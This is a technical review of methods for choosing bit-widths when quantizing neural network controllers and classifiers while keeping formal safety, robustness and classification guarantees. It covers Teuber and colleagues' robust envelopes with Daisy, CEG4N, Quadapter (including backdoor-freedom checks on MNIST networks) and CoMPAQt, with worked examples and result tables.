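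The theorem's condition is sufficient for the envelope to be robust, but not always necessary. It may fail in a state that satisfies the invariant but never occurs, which a stronger invariant could rule out. But if the invariant is the same as the starting condition, a failure means the envelope isn't robust, because the machine could start in that state. Teuber and colleagues say that many existing proofs use such an invariant.

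### Checking the network under error

A robust envelope contains a good command for every situation, but the network might choose a different one. The second theorem therefore replaces "there is a command" with the network's own command:

∀s ∀r ∀u ∀w: Inv(s) ∧ Sense(s, r) ∧ Net(r, u) ∧ Act(u, w) → Allowed(s, w)

If this condition holds, the machine stays safe indefinitely under the stated errors. Net is the reference network, computed in exact arithmetic. The quantized network doesn't appear in the condition, but the theorem still covers it if its command is always within δ of the reference command, because that command is then one of the values of w that the condition allows for.

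For a simple limit such as the robot's, this condition is the tightened requirement derived earlier for linear properties, so the reference controller must satisfy T·v ≤ p − T·δ instead of T·v ≤ p. Because the network in the condition is real-valued, Teuber and colleagues can use existing verifiers for such networks. Verifiers that model the integer arithmetic bit by bit do not accept the real-valued polynomial constraints that these envelopes produce.

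Teuber and colleagues try this on the robot with a controller that is a one-line formula rather than a neural network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10)

With M = 10, T = 1 and no errors, the distance left after a cycle is p²/(p + 10), which is never negative. But at p = 0.5 it is only about 0.02, so a speed error of 0.25 would cause a collision.

They therefore lower M to 9.5, which makes the robot 0.5 slower everywhere and has it reverse when it is very close to the wall. Let the sensor be off by a and the speed by b, and write q = p + a for the reading. The distance left after a cycle is then

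q²/(q + 10) + 0.5 − a − b

This cannot be negative if neither error exceeds 0.25, since the reduction of 0.5 in M equals the largest possible sum of the two errors. Teuber and colleagues proved the full condition with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for one wall and for two walls 100 apart, with and without the sensor error.

Checking the envelope first helps an engineer tell whether a failure comes from the envelope or the controller. With the forward-only envelope, the second condition fails for every controller. Without the first theorem, an engineer might spend a long time retraining the network when the problem is the envelope.

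### Handing the tolerance to Daisy

The tolerated error δ becomes the target for Daisy, the tool that lowers bit-widths group by group. Daisy also needs a range for the inputs, here distances from 0 to 100, and the two-wall proof shows that the robot stays within that range.

A uniform 32-bit version of the formula takes 68 cycles and has a proven rounding error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶. Safety allows an error of 0.25, about 46,000 times larger. With that target, Daisy produced a mixed version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 cycles. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, and 46,000 is about 2^15.5, so for this small formula the 15-bit saving is almost all that the tolerance allowed.

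The error δ can include motor inaccuracy as well as rounding. If a motor is off by up to 0.1, only 0.15 remains for rounding error. Teuber and colleagues give Daisy all of δ as its target, so the resulting programs are proved safe only if the actuators carry out commands exactly.

Daisy requires a neural network's program to be written out as single operations, without loops. Teuber and colleagues automated this step and added another that restores the loops afterwards, so that the program is short enough for the hardware compiler to handle.

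### Cruise control and collision avoidance

They applied the method to four real networks. Two control a car's distance from the car ahead, and each has 256 ReLU neurons and about 12,000 parameters. The other two belong to VCAS, a system that prevents mid-air collisions by advising pilots to climb or descend, and each has six layers of 45 ReLU neurons.

| | Cruise control, continuous | Cruise control, discrete | VCAS, "do not climb" | VCAS, "do not descend" |
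|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.0 | 0.01 | 25⁻³ | 25⁻³ |
| Verification without error | 2.02 min | 59 s | 18.92 min | 15.75 min |
| Verification with error | 9.3 min | 1 min | 27.45 min | 19.1 min |
| Synthesis | 1.53 h | 2.01 h | 1.73 h | 1.82 h |
| Uniform width | 32 bits | 32 bits | 42 bits | 42 bits |
| Mixed widths | 31–32 bits | 29–32 bits | up to 42 bits | up to 42 bits |
| Bits saved by mixing | 3.66% | 2.14% | 6.18% | 5.2% |
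| Cycles | 567 | 579 | 655 | 656 |

The bound for the collision-avoidance networks would be 0.000064 if 25⁻³ is meant literally. That figure is somewhat uncertain because 25⁻³ is an unusual way to write an error bound.

The continuous cruise controller outputs an acceleration. Earlier work had proved it safe in exact arithmetic with an envelope that allowed any command as long as full braking could still prevent a crash. That envelope was not robust, for the same reason as the forward-only robot. In the most dangerous state it allows, only full braking avoids a crash, so braking even slightly less hard than commanded causes one. Teuber and colleagues rewrote the envelope to leave a margin, proved the new version safe and robust, and then showed that the existing network satisfies it with an error of 1.0. This was the only network that took much longer to verify than before, which they attribute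 to a more complicated specification.

The discrete cruise controller is a classifier that scores three actions (brake, keep the current speed relative to the car ahead, accelerate) and takes the one with the highest score. Because two actions tie in some states, no error bound can prove that the quantized network always chooses the same action as the reference network, but safety doesn't require this when both tied actions are allowed. If each score is off by at most 0.01, the quantized network can choose only an action whose reference score is within 0.02 of the highest, so it is safe if all those actions are allowed. The verifier confirmed that the network is safe under this error.

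VCAS has a separate network for each possible current advisory. The two in the table are used when the current advisory is "do not climb" or "do not descend". Earlier work had proved these two safe in exact arithmetic but found the complete set of networks unsafe. Proving the quantized versions of these two safe therefore does not show that the whole system is safe.

Mixing the widths gained little. Only the discrete cruise controller became faster than its uniform version, by 0.69%, or about four cycles. The reported saving of 3.66% for the continuous controller is slightly puzzling, because if every number has 31 or 32 bits, the saving over a uniform 32 bits can't exceed one bit in 32, or 3.1%.

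### Why a tolerance of 1.0 still takes 32 bits

The continuous cruise controller tolerates an error of 1.0, four times what the robot tolerates, yet its program needs 31 and 32 bits, while the robot's needs at most 17. The safety proof sets the acceptable error, and Daisy then computes an upper bound on the error at a given width. The difference in bit-widths comes from this second step, where Daisy's bound may be far above the error that actually occurs.

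Daisy raises the uniform width until its error bound meets the target. It stopped at 32 bits for the cruise controller, so the bound must have been above the target of 1.0 at 31 bits and no more than 1.0 at 32. One more bit roughly halves the bound, so it was probably still above 0.5 at 32 bits. The bound for the robot's formula at 32 bits was 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, about 100,000 times smaller.

Overestimated ranges can inflate the error bound for a network by making Daisy reserve too many integer bits. Suppose Daisy concludes that a neuron could reach a million, although it never exceeds 100 in practice. A signed 32-bit number then has 21 bits for the sign and the integer part and 11 for the fraction, so the steps are 1/2048. If three more layers each multiply the error by up to ten, an error of one step can grow to almost 0.5 at the output. The analysis can also inflate the bound by assuming that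 all the rounding errors push the output in the same direction.

The two cruise controllers support this explanation. They have the same hidden layers, and the discrete one had to meet a target 100 times stricter. If Daisy's bound had been equally loose for both, the discrete controller would have needed six or seven more bits, but both needed 32. The trained weights, and the ranges the analysis derived from them, evidently mattered at least as much as δ.

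Teuber and colleagues do not report the actual errors of the finished programs, so we can't measure directly how loose the bound is. Some networks magnify rounding errors strongly, and for them the long numbers would be justified. But networks of a similar size often lose little accuracy at 8 bits, so an actual error near 0.5 at 32 bits would be surprising. If the bound is the problem, tighter ranges could save many bits, while a better safety proof that doubled δ from 1.0 to 2.0 would save only about one.

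### Why they did not use Aster

Lohar led the development of Aster and is an author of both systems described here. Nexus uses Aster. Teuber and colleagues considered Aster for the later method but decided against it because the solver it depends on limits it to 32 bits, and its overestimated ranges make deeper networks infeasible.

The first limit rules out both collision-avoidance networks if they need close to 42 bits, while Daisy supports widths up to 64 bits. The second limit had already kept Nexus from producing a program for the seven-layer cruise controller. POPiX, another tool for fixed-point programs, also chooses widths by integer programming, but its error bounds are not sound because it estimates the ranges from sample runs.

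Daisy's disadvantage is that it is slow, taking between one and a half and two hours for each of the four networks, and its search gets slower as the number of parameters grows. Verification took less than half an hour per network, and its time grows with the number of ReLU neurons instead.

Building the control envelope takes further work, which has to be done first. Someone has to model the physics, find a rule that is both safe and robust, and prove that it is. Published envelopes exist for several kinds of vehicle and aircraft, and *CESAR* describes an algorithm that can fill in an envelope's conditions automatically from a sketch of its form, the possible actions and the differential equations. But an envelope proved safe in exact arithmetic may need changes before it can tolerate any rounding, as the cruise-control example shows.

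## CEG4N and Quadapter: searching for bit-widths that keep a property

CEG4N and Quadapter choose bit-widths by checking candidates against a property of the quantized network's outputs, whereas Aster and Daisy choose them to meet a fixed error target. For CEG4N, the property is that the quantized network outputs the same class as the reference network. Quadapter accepts any property that can be expressed as linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, provided the reference network has it. Both tools quantize only the weights and biases and leave the activations in full precision, so their proofs don't cover a network that runs entirely on integers.

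### Guesses and counterexamples

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) divides the search between an optimizer and a verifier. The optimizer looks for the assignment of bit-widths with the smallest sum over the layers for which the quantized network gives every input on a short list the same class as the reference network. Testing an assignment takes little compute because it only requires running the quantized network on those few inputs.

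The verifier then searches the whole input set X for an input that the two networks classify differently. If there is none, the search ends with a proof. If the verifier finds one, this counterexample is added to the list and the optimizer runs again.

Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and a score for each of the classes A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(0.7x₁), h₂ = ReLU(0.4x₂)

A = 0.9h₁, B = 1.1h₂

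X contains every input whose coordinates are within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.7). The reference network classifies every input in X as A, and A's smallest lead is 0.441 − 0.352 = 0.089, at the corner (0.7, 0.8). Each layer can have one, two or three fractional bits. The list starts with the centre of X.

In the first round, the optimizer tries one fractional bit in both layers, which makes every weight a multiple of 0.5. Both hidden weights become 0.5 and both output weights become 1. At the centre, A still wins by 0.40 to 0.35, so the optimizer proposes this assignment. The verifier finds the corner (0.7, 0.8), where B wins by 0.40 to 0.35, and adds it to the list.

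In the second round, the optimizer has to add another bit. Adding it to the output layer changes nothing, because 0.9 and 1.1 still round to 1. Adding it to the hidden layer changes the weights there to 0.75 and 0.5, and A now wins at the centre and at the corner, where the scores are 0.525 and 0.40. The verifier finds no counterexample this time, because A's lead, 0.75x₁ − 0.5x₂, is smallest at that corner and is 0.125 there.

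In the final network, A's score is off by up to 0.108, which is more than the reference network's smallest lead. This assignment would therefore have failed the margin condition, although it never changes the class in X.

If the optimizer always found the assignment with the fewest bits that works on its list, the final answer would also use the fewest bits possible for all of X, because any assignment that works on X also works on the list. Matos and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a small population of candidates and can miss the best one. In their tuning runs on seven-layer networks, it found the best assignment in all 100 runs with 750 generations, in 98 with 700, and in none with 50. They settled on 110 generations per layer. Trying every assignment would have been impractical, since seven layers with 2 to 52 bits each allow about 900 billion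 assignments.

The verifier is ESBMC, a tool that checks C programs with SMT solvers. Matos and colleagues write both networks as C functions that compute in double precision and differ only in their stored weights and biases.

### What equal classes carry over

Matos and colleagues assume that the reference network is already safe, or robust, on X. CEG4N does not check this assumption. If it holds, the quantized network inherits every property that depends only on the chosen class. If the reference network misclassifies an input in X, a successful proof guarantees that the quantized network assigns it the same wrong class.

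Limits on the scores themselves, such as the ACAS Xu limit on "clear of conflict", do not carry over. Neither does the size of the winning class's lead, so rounding the activations afterwards could change the class.

The loop can get stuck without the assumption. In the formal description, the verifier checks whether the quantized network outputs the expected class, while the optimizer checks whether it agrees with the reference network. If both networks make the same mistake at some input, the verifier reports a counterexample, but the failed bit-width assignment already meets the optimizer's condition there, so the optimizer can return it again. The sample code in the paper avoids this problem by comparing the two networks directly.

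Requiring the two networks to assign equal classes is also very strict near a class boundary. In the example, the reference network switches class where x₁ = 0.698x₂, and the quantized one where x₁ = 0.667x₂. The networks assign different classes to any input between these lines, such as (0.68, 1). Extra bits narrow the gap but seldom close it, so the loop can realistically succeed only if X contains no inputs near the boundary.

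### How much CEG4N proved

Matos and colleagues tested the loop on ACAS Xu, MNIST and two small data sets, Iris (measurements of flowers) and Seeds (measurements of wheat grains). They generally picked one sample input for each class and required the quantized network to give the same class as the original network throughout a region around that input.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Bits per layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
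|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 4, 3 | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Seeds, smaller | 2 | 4, 3 | 88.1% | 85.7% |
| Seeds, larger | 15 | 4, 2 | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| MNIST, smaller | 10 | 4, 3 | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, larger | 25 | 3, 3 | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ACAS Xu, five networks | 300 each | 5 to 14 | – | – |

The drop of ten percentage points in accuracy between the two Iris networks means that at least a tenth of the test flowers changed class. The proof is still correct, but it covers only three regions, one for each species. Matos and colleagues give no radius for these regions, so it is hard to say how much of the input space the regions cover.

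The runs on Iris, Seeds and ACAS Xu took a few minutes, while those on MNIST took hours. For MNIST, the proofs succeeded only when Matos and colleagues restricted the region to a random handful of the 784 pixels, ten at most. When all the pixels could vary, the verifier timed out on both networks. (Their text mentions four timeouts, but their results list two.)

Every successful run finished in one round because the verifier found no counterexample to the optimizer's first proposal. These experiments therefore give no evidence about how well counterexamples guide the search.

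The ACAS Xu widths average 8.4 bits, far below the 42 bits that Daisy needed for the VCAS networks, but the tasks are very different. Daisy had to bound the rounding error of every operation over all the states in the safety proof. CEG4N had to keep the class the same in six or seven regions per network, and its activations were in double precision.

Matos and colleagues compared CEG4N with an adapted version of GPFQ, which quantizes a network one neuron at a time without proving equivalence. GPFQ reached only 23.3% accuracy on Iris, but on the smaller MNIST network it reached 91.3%, against 86.7% for CEG4N. CEG4N's optimizer minimizes bits subject to agreement on a few inputs and does not optimize accuracy on the rest of the data.

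In *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues extended the tests to more ACAS Xu networks, deeper MNIST networks and image networks for CIFAR-10. They also added a second verifier, NNEquiv, which divides the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear and compares the networks on each piece. The loop can also use a looser requirement, that the outputs differ by at most ε. Requiring equal classes helps when an engineer quantizes in stages, because if the 8-bit network agrees with the reference and the 4-bit network agrees with the 8-bit one, the 4-bit network also agrees with the reference. With error bounds, two stages that each allow a difference of ε guarantee only that the final outputs are within 2ε of the reference.

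CEG4N's first author, Matos Júnior, continued the work in his doctoral thesis, *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement* (2025). He reports that CEG4N preserves accuracy better than GPFQ, particularly in small and sparse networks, but that larger networks are still difficult because formal verification is computationally demanding.

### Working backwards from the property

CEG4N's verifier has to analyse two complete networks at once, and its answer does not directly show which layer needs more bits. *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Quadapter, which first works out how much each layer's values can change without breaking the property. Three of these researchers had earlier built QEBVerif.

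Quadapter works backwards from Y, the set of allowed outputs. For the last hidden layer, it computes a set of weighted sums from which the rest of the reference network always produces an output in Y. Then, for each earlier layer back to the first, it computes a set of weighted sums that always lead to sums in the next layer's set. We can call these the layers' safe sets.

An exact safe set can have an extremely complicated shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the search to one family of shapes, based on the reference network's own values. They use DeepPoly, an abstract interpretation method that bounds each neuron between two linear expressions in the inputs, l(x) and u(x). If w is the width of the neuron's whole range, the safe set allows a sum z with

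l(x) − χ·w/2 ≤ z ≤ u(x) + χ·w/2

All neurons in a layer share the same χ. At χ = 0, the set is the enclosure that DeepPoly computed for the reference network. A positive χ allows quantization to change the values, and a larger χ is better because it allows larger changes.

Quadapter computes the largest χ for which every point in the set is safe. A MILP solver finds a single solution, so it cannot directly check a condition on every point. Zhang and colleagues instead solve for the smallest χ at which some point falls outside the next layer's safe set. Any slightly smaller χ is then safe.

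After computing the safe sets, Quadapter works forward through the network to choose the bit-widths. It gives the first layer enough integer bits for its weights and biases, then tries from 1 to 16 fractional bits in increasing order. For each width, it uses DeepPoly to enclose the values the quantized layer can produce. It keeps the first width whose enclosure fits inside the safe set, then moves on to the next layer with the earlier ones already quantized. If no width fits, it stops and returns "unknown".

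When Quadapter reaches the output layer, every layer is quantized, and the network's outputs must fit inside Y. Passing this check is enough to prove that the quantized network is safe. Quadapter uses the hidden layers' safe sets only to guide its choice of bit-widths.

### Why a safe set can demand too many bits

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

z = x + 0.2, y = 2·ReLU(z)

Suppose the property requires y to be at most 2.6. The reference network's output never exceeds 2.4, so it satisfies the property. The exact safe set for z is every value up to 1.3, with no lower limit.

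Quadapter's safe set is smaller. Here l(x) and u(x) are both x + 0.2, and w is 1. At x = 1, the sum is 1.2 and can rise by only 0.1, so χ is just under 0.2. The shape is symmetric and uses the same allowance for every x, so the safe set for this layer is an error bound that keeps z within about 0.1 of x + 0.2 everywhere.

With one fractional bit, the bias of 0.2 rounds to 0 and z becomes x, which is 0.2 below the reference value, so Quadapter rejects this bit-width. With two fractional bits, the bias becomes 0.25, z is 0.05 above the reference value, and Quadapter accepts. But the one-bit network's output is 2x, which never exceeds 2, so one bit was enough to keep the property.

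The smaller set is sound because all its points also belong to the exact safe set, but using it makes Quadapter reject some harmless widths. DeepPoly's overestimation adds to this, because Quadapter may then require an enclosure that is too large to fit inside a safe set that is too small.

The losses build up toward the input, because each layer's safe set must map into the next layer's, which is already too small. In the deepest networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, χ approached zero in some tasks, which leaves almost no room for rounding. A faster method without MILP usually gave an even smaller χ in the early layers. For the 512-neuron MNIST network at radius 4, it took 58 seconds on average, compared with 29 minutes for the MILP method. The MILP method also exceeded the two-hour limit on five tasks, but Zhang and colleagues chose it for its larger χ in the early layers.

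### Robustness around 50 images

They trained four networks on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey-scale pictures of clothing. For each network, they chose 50 test images and radii from 1 to 5, which makes 250 tasks. They also tested a relaxed version of Quadapter that lets some neurons in each hidden layer, for example a quarter, leave their safe sets but is still sound because it keeps the full check at the output.

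| Network (hidden neurons) | Original accuracy | Strict: solved | Strict: bits | Strict: accuracy | Relaxed: solved | Relaxed: bits | Relaxed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 100 | 97.8% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.6% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | 97.6% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.1% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 97.4% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.5% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.1% |
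| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 98.2% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.5% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 97.0% |
| Fashion, 1 × 100 | 87.9% | 250 | 6, 4 | 78.5% | 250 | 4, 4 | 83.9% |
| Fashion, 2 × 100 | 88.5% | 249 | 8, 6, 3 | 79.4% | 248 | 5, 4, 4 | 84.6% |
| Fashion, 3 × 100 | 87.2% | 180 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 74.2% | 222 | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 85.7% |
| Fashion, 2 × 512 | 88.7% | 221 | 8, 7, 3 | 76.0% | 220 | 4, 4, 4 | 83.1% |

The bit-widths are averages over the solved tasks. The strict version solved 1,801 of the 2,000 tasks, or 90%, and the relaxed version 1,874, or 94%. Average times for the strict version ranged from 17 seconds for the smallest Fashion-MNIST network to 20 minutes for the largest MNIST network. For the 512-neuron networks, almost all the unsolved tasks timed out in the backward step. With three hidden layers, the strict version failed because the safe sets were too small.

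These success rates apply to fairly easy tasks, because Zhang and colleagues used only images for which DeepPoly could already prove the reference network robust.

The strict version gives the early layers far more bits than the last one, but many of those bits serve only to stay inside an undersized safe set. The relaxed version reduces the first layer from 11 bits to 8 in the three-layer MNIST network and from 8 to 4 in the 512-neuron networks, so the strict version's widths are not evidence that early layers need high precision. The relaxed version often gives the last layer one more bit, partly because Zhang and colleagues raised its minimum from one fractional bit to two. They had found that one fractional bit could satisfy the check for the current layer but leave no workable width for the next.

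The strict version loses between 9 and 13 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, although Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. As with CEG4N, the proof covers one small region and does not guarantee accuracy across the whole test set.

Each task also has its own bit-width assignment, so the widths that keep the network robust on one image may not do so on another. Using the widest of these widths for each layer would not guarantee robustness on every image, because extra bits can break it. To ship one network, an engineer needs a single assignment that passes the check for all the chosen images together.

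### Backdoors and shared bit-widths

In the backdoor experiments, Zhang and colleagues do look for a shared assignment. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets an attacker make the network pick a target class by stamping a small patch, the trigger, onto almost any image. They count a network as free of backdoors, for a given patch size, position and target class, if no trigger succeeds on at least 90% of images.

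For a single image, the absence of a working trigger can be written as a safety property. X contains every version of the image with arbitrary pixels inside the patch, and Y contains the outputs for which the target class does not have the highest score. If the property holds, no trigger works on that image. This does not rule out a trigger with a 90% success rate, which can fail on one image in ten.

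Zhang and colleagues therefore draw images in random groups of five. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at most 41% of groups should contain an image that resists it. If clearly more than 41% of the groups contain an image that Quadapter can protect with a margin, a trigger that strong probably does not exist. They keep drawing groups until there is enough evidence for a statistical test that allows a 5% rate for each kind of error. With these settings, the quickest way to pass is 12 successful groups in a row.

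Quadapter keeps one image from each successful group and searches for a single bit-width assignment that works for all of them, so the assignment has to satisfy at least 12 properties at once. The proof for each image is exact, but the claim that the network has no backdoor is statistical.

The tests covered networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Five patch positions and ten target classes make 50 tasks for each network and patch size:

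| Network | 3 × 3 patch: solved | Bits | Time | 5 × 5 patch: solved | Bits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 100 | 49 | 12, 4 | 8 min | 44 | 10, 4 | 10 min |
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | 43 | 15, 8, 4 | 18 min | 26 | 12, 8, 4 | 22 min |
| Fashion, 1 × 100 | 50 | 12, 4 | 8 min | 46 | 9, 4 | 9 min |
| Fashion, 2 × 100 | 40 | 13, 7, 4 | 19 min | 32 | 11, 8, 4 | 18 min |

The first layer needs about twice as many bits here as in the robustness tests, probably in part because one bit-width assignment has to work for many images. Accuracy falls less, by at most 2.6 percentage points.

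The average number of bits used in the first layer falls as patches get larger, even though larger patches give the attacker more freedom. This is probably because the averages include only solved tasks, and with larger patches the tasks that would have needed the most bits remained unsolved. Success also varied with the target class, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why.

### When the search fails

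For local robustness, CEG4N and Quadapter prove the same thing. If the reference network gives one class throughout X, a quantized network that agrees with it throughout X gives that class too. For the backdoor property, they prove different things. If the target class is 0, a stamped image of a 4 may be classified as a 9 under one patch and a 7 under another without violating the property. Quadapter only has to keep the quantized network from classifying the image as 0, whereas CEG4N would have to reproduce the reference network's boundary between 9 and 7 exactly.

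Either tool can fail to find a suitable assignment even when one exists. CEG4N reports failure if it has raised every layer to 52 bits and the verifier still finds a counterexample. With a perfect optimizer, this would prove that no assignment between 2 and 52 bits works, because the optimizer would propose the maximum only after every assignment with fewer bits had failed on some input in the list. But CEG4N uses a genetic algorithm, which may have missed a good assignment. The failures on MNIST were timeouts, and the bit-widths still being checked had passed when fewer pixels could vary, so they may well be correct.

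Quadapter's "unknown" is even weaker. If the small network with the bias of 0.2 were limited to one fractional bit, Quadapter would return "unknown" even though that network is safe. It also never goes back to an earlier layer, so a width that barely fits can leave later layers without a solution when one more bit would have given them one. Not going back makes the search fast. With 16 possible widths and three layers, Quadapter tries at most 48 settings, compared with 4,096 possible assignments.

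Zhang and colleagues criticize CEG4N for needing frequent equivalence checks, which they say take 20 minutes for networks with 100 neurons. But in the 2022 experiments, CEG4N never needed more than one round, and it could not complete even that for an MNIST network with ten hidden neurons when all 784 pixels could vary. Quadapter handled two layers of 512 neurons with all pixels varying, because it checks the quantized network with fast bounds and uses the exact solver on only one layer at a time.

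## CoMPAQt: finding every input that quantization reclassifies

CEG4N works only in regions away from the class boundaries. Over the whole input space, quantization almost always changes the class of some inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, ask whether a system can identify all of these inputs and correct their classifications as the inputs arrive. For each class, their system, CoMPAQt, computes the highest confidence the quantized network can have when it disagrees with the reference network. The device then accepts only answers with higher confidence.

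An earlier tool, *QNNRepair* (2023), corrects the quantized network's weights with a MILP solver, but it measures agreement on a finite set of tests. CoMPAQt's guarantee covers every input whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, including images unlike any in the training data.

### A bound on decisions

Confidence here means the lead of the chosen class's score over the next-highest score, not the softmax share. For a class c, the QEF bound (Quantized Error compared to Floating-point) is the largest lead that c can have in the quantized network at an input where the reference network chooses something else:

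d_c = max over x of [N̂(x)_c − max N̂(x)_j over j ≠ c], where N̂ chooses c and N does not

If the quantized network chooses c with a lead above d_c, the reference network must choose c too, because otherwise d_c would not be the maximum. With a lead of d_c or less, the networks may disagree.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a small network, whose two classes we can call A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.63), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

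A = h₁, B = h₂ + 0.01

The quantized network uses 4 bits, in steps of 1/15, for the inputs, weights and hidden values, and floating point for the biases and sums. At the input (0.7, 0), the reference network scores A at 0 and B at 0.01, so it chooses B. In the quantized network, 0.7 becomes 11/15 and the weight 0.9 becomes 14/15. The first hidden sum is then 0.054, which rounds up to 1/15, and the network chooses A because it scores A at 0.067 and B at 0.01.

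This network has only 256 possible pairs of quantized inputs, few enough to check them all. Where the quantized network chooses A and the reference network does not, A's largest lead in the quantized network is 0.057, at (0.7, 0), so d_A is 0.057.

A bound on the outputs is less useful here than the QEF bound. A's score can be off by as much as 0.107, so the margin condition guarantees the class only if the lead is above 0.213. At (0.8, 0), the quantized network classifies the input as A with a lead of 0.123. That lead is large enough to prove with the QEF bound that the reference network agrees, but not with the output bound. The error of 0.107 occurs near (0.967, 0.3), where both networks give A. An output bound includes such errors even though they don't change the class, while the QEF bound counts only inputs that change class. Bounding the change in the lead directly would give 0.113,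 which is just small enough to guarantee the class at (0.8, 0) but still twice the QEF bound.

In their work on VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues also restricted the comparison to confident inputs, but they used the reference network's confidence. A device would have to run the reference network to check whether an input qualifies, which defeats the purpose of quantizing it. CoMPAQt uses the quantized network's lead, which the device computes anyway.

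### Making the search tractable

Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input that two ReLU networks classify differently is NP-complete, and quantization makes the search larger. CoMPAQt puts both networks into one mixed-integer program with a shared input. For a given class c, the program requires that the reference network not output c and that the quantized network output c with a lead of at least d, and it maximizes d.

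Rounding makes a quantized network harder to encode than the reference network. A ReLU in the reference network needs one 0–1 variable. An exact encoding of a b-bit quantized ReLU needs b variables for the steps and two for the clamping at either end, or ten per neuron at 8 bits. CoMPAQt drops the b variables and requires only that the rounded value lie within half a step of the sum. On a graph, this replaces the staircase of rounded values with a parallelogram around it. CoMPAQt still uses one 0–1 variable to separate zero from positive outputs, and uses a second to mark values clamped at the top only if the sum can reach the top of the range.

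If the sum can go only slightly above the ceiling, CoMPAQt removes the second variable by replacing the lower edge of the parallelogram with a flatter line. This line reaches the ceiling where the sum is largest, which turns the shape into a trapezoid. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the step is 1/15. If the sum can reach 1.05, the trapezoid's error is at most 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.1, so CoMPAQt uses it. If the sum can reach 1.2, the error could be 0.17, so CoMPAQt keeps both variables.

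These shapes allow combinations of values that the quantized network never produces. CoMPAQt rules out many of them by bounding the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the reference network, much as QEBVerif does. It bounds each difference once with interval arithmetic and once with two small optimizations limited to 10 seconds each, then keeps the tighter bounds. In the example, the first hidden value of the quantized network is at most 0.07 below or 0.11 above its reference value.

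Every approximation can only raise d_c, so the bound stays valid but may send more inputs for correction than necessary. The same applies when the solver runs out of time, because it still returns an upper limit on the maximum.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested how much each part contributes on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. At 16 bits, the exact encoding alone reached the time limit of 1.5 hours with an average bound of 5.54. Adding the limits on the differences lowered the bound to 0.23. Adding the parallelograms and trapezoids then cut the average time from 1.46 hours to 0.46 without loosening the bound. At 8 bits, the average bounds for the three stages were 3.38, 1.36 and 1.14, and all three stages reached the time limit.

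### When the lead is too small

If the lead is at or below the bound, the device cannot rule out a disagreement, though the answer may still be correct. CoMPAQt has two ways to handle such an input.

Adaptive precision refinement stores the reference network and several quantized versions of it, for example with 8, 12 and 16 bits. Each quantized version has its own bounds. Suppose the bounds for a class are 10, 5 and 1, and the 8-bit network chooses that class with a lead of 2. The lead is below 10, so the device can't accept the answer. It skips the 12-bit network, whose bound of 5 is also above 2, and runs the 16-bit one. If the new lead exceeds the 16-bit bound for the class chosen, the device returns that class. Otherwise it runs the reference network and returns its answer.

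The result is therefore always the reference network's class. The device checks every answer against the bound for the network that produced it, so the method does not rely on more bits always being better. Giacobbe and colleagues found that this is untrue for individual images.

The second method trains several networks from different random starting points and quantizes them all to the same width, so it doesn't need to store wider networks. It returns the first answer whose lead exceeds the bound of the network that produced it. If no answer meets this condition, it returns the original quantized network's answer with a warning.

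This guarantee only ensures that an accepted answer from the second network agrees with that network's own floating-point version, which may disagree with the original reference network. For example, the first quantized network might correctly choose A but with too small a lead to be accepted, and the second might choose B with a large enough lead. The system then returns B and marks it as consistent. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state a theorem that the ensemble's inconsistencies are a subset of the original network's, but this example contradicts it if consistency means agreement with the original reference network.

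### How many inputs need a second look

They tested CoMPAQt on MNIST and two tabular datasets of personal data, Adult and Credit. The task in Adult is to predict from 14 features whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task in Credit is to predict from 23 features whether a client will default on a payment. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the convolutional ones have two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The table covers networks quantized after training, with scales wide enough to avoid clamping. "Sent on" is the share of test inputs whose lead does not exceed the bound.

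| Network | Average bound, 8 bits | Changed class, 8 bits | Sent on, 8 bits | Sent on, 12 bits | Sent on, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 × 50 | 1.47 | 1.3% | 36.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Adult, convolutional | 1.23 | 3.0% | 40.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 19.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Credit, convolutional | 0.73 | 0.5% | 24.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 1.85 | 1.3% | 86.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
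| MNIST, convolutional | 6.80 | 1.0% | 85.0% | 5.1% | 0.4% |

At 8 bits, quantization changes the class that the fully connected MNIST network assigns to about one test image in 75, but the device has to forward six in seven. The approximations add to this excess, but part of it would remain even if the solver found the exact maximum, because a single unusual input anywhere in the input space can raise the bound for every ordinary image. The average time per class ranged from 0.4 hours to the 1.5-hour limit on 32 processor cores. Many settings were at or near the limit, so more computing time might tighten some of the bounds.

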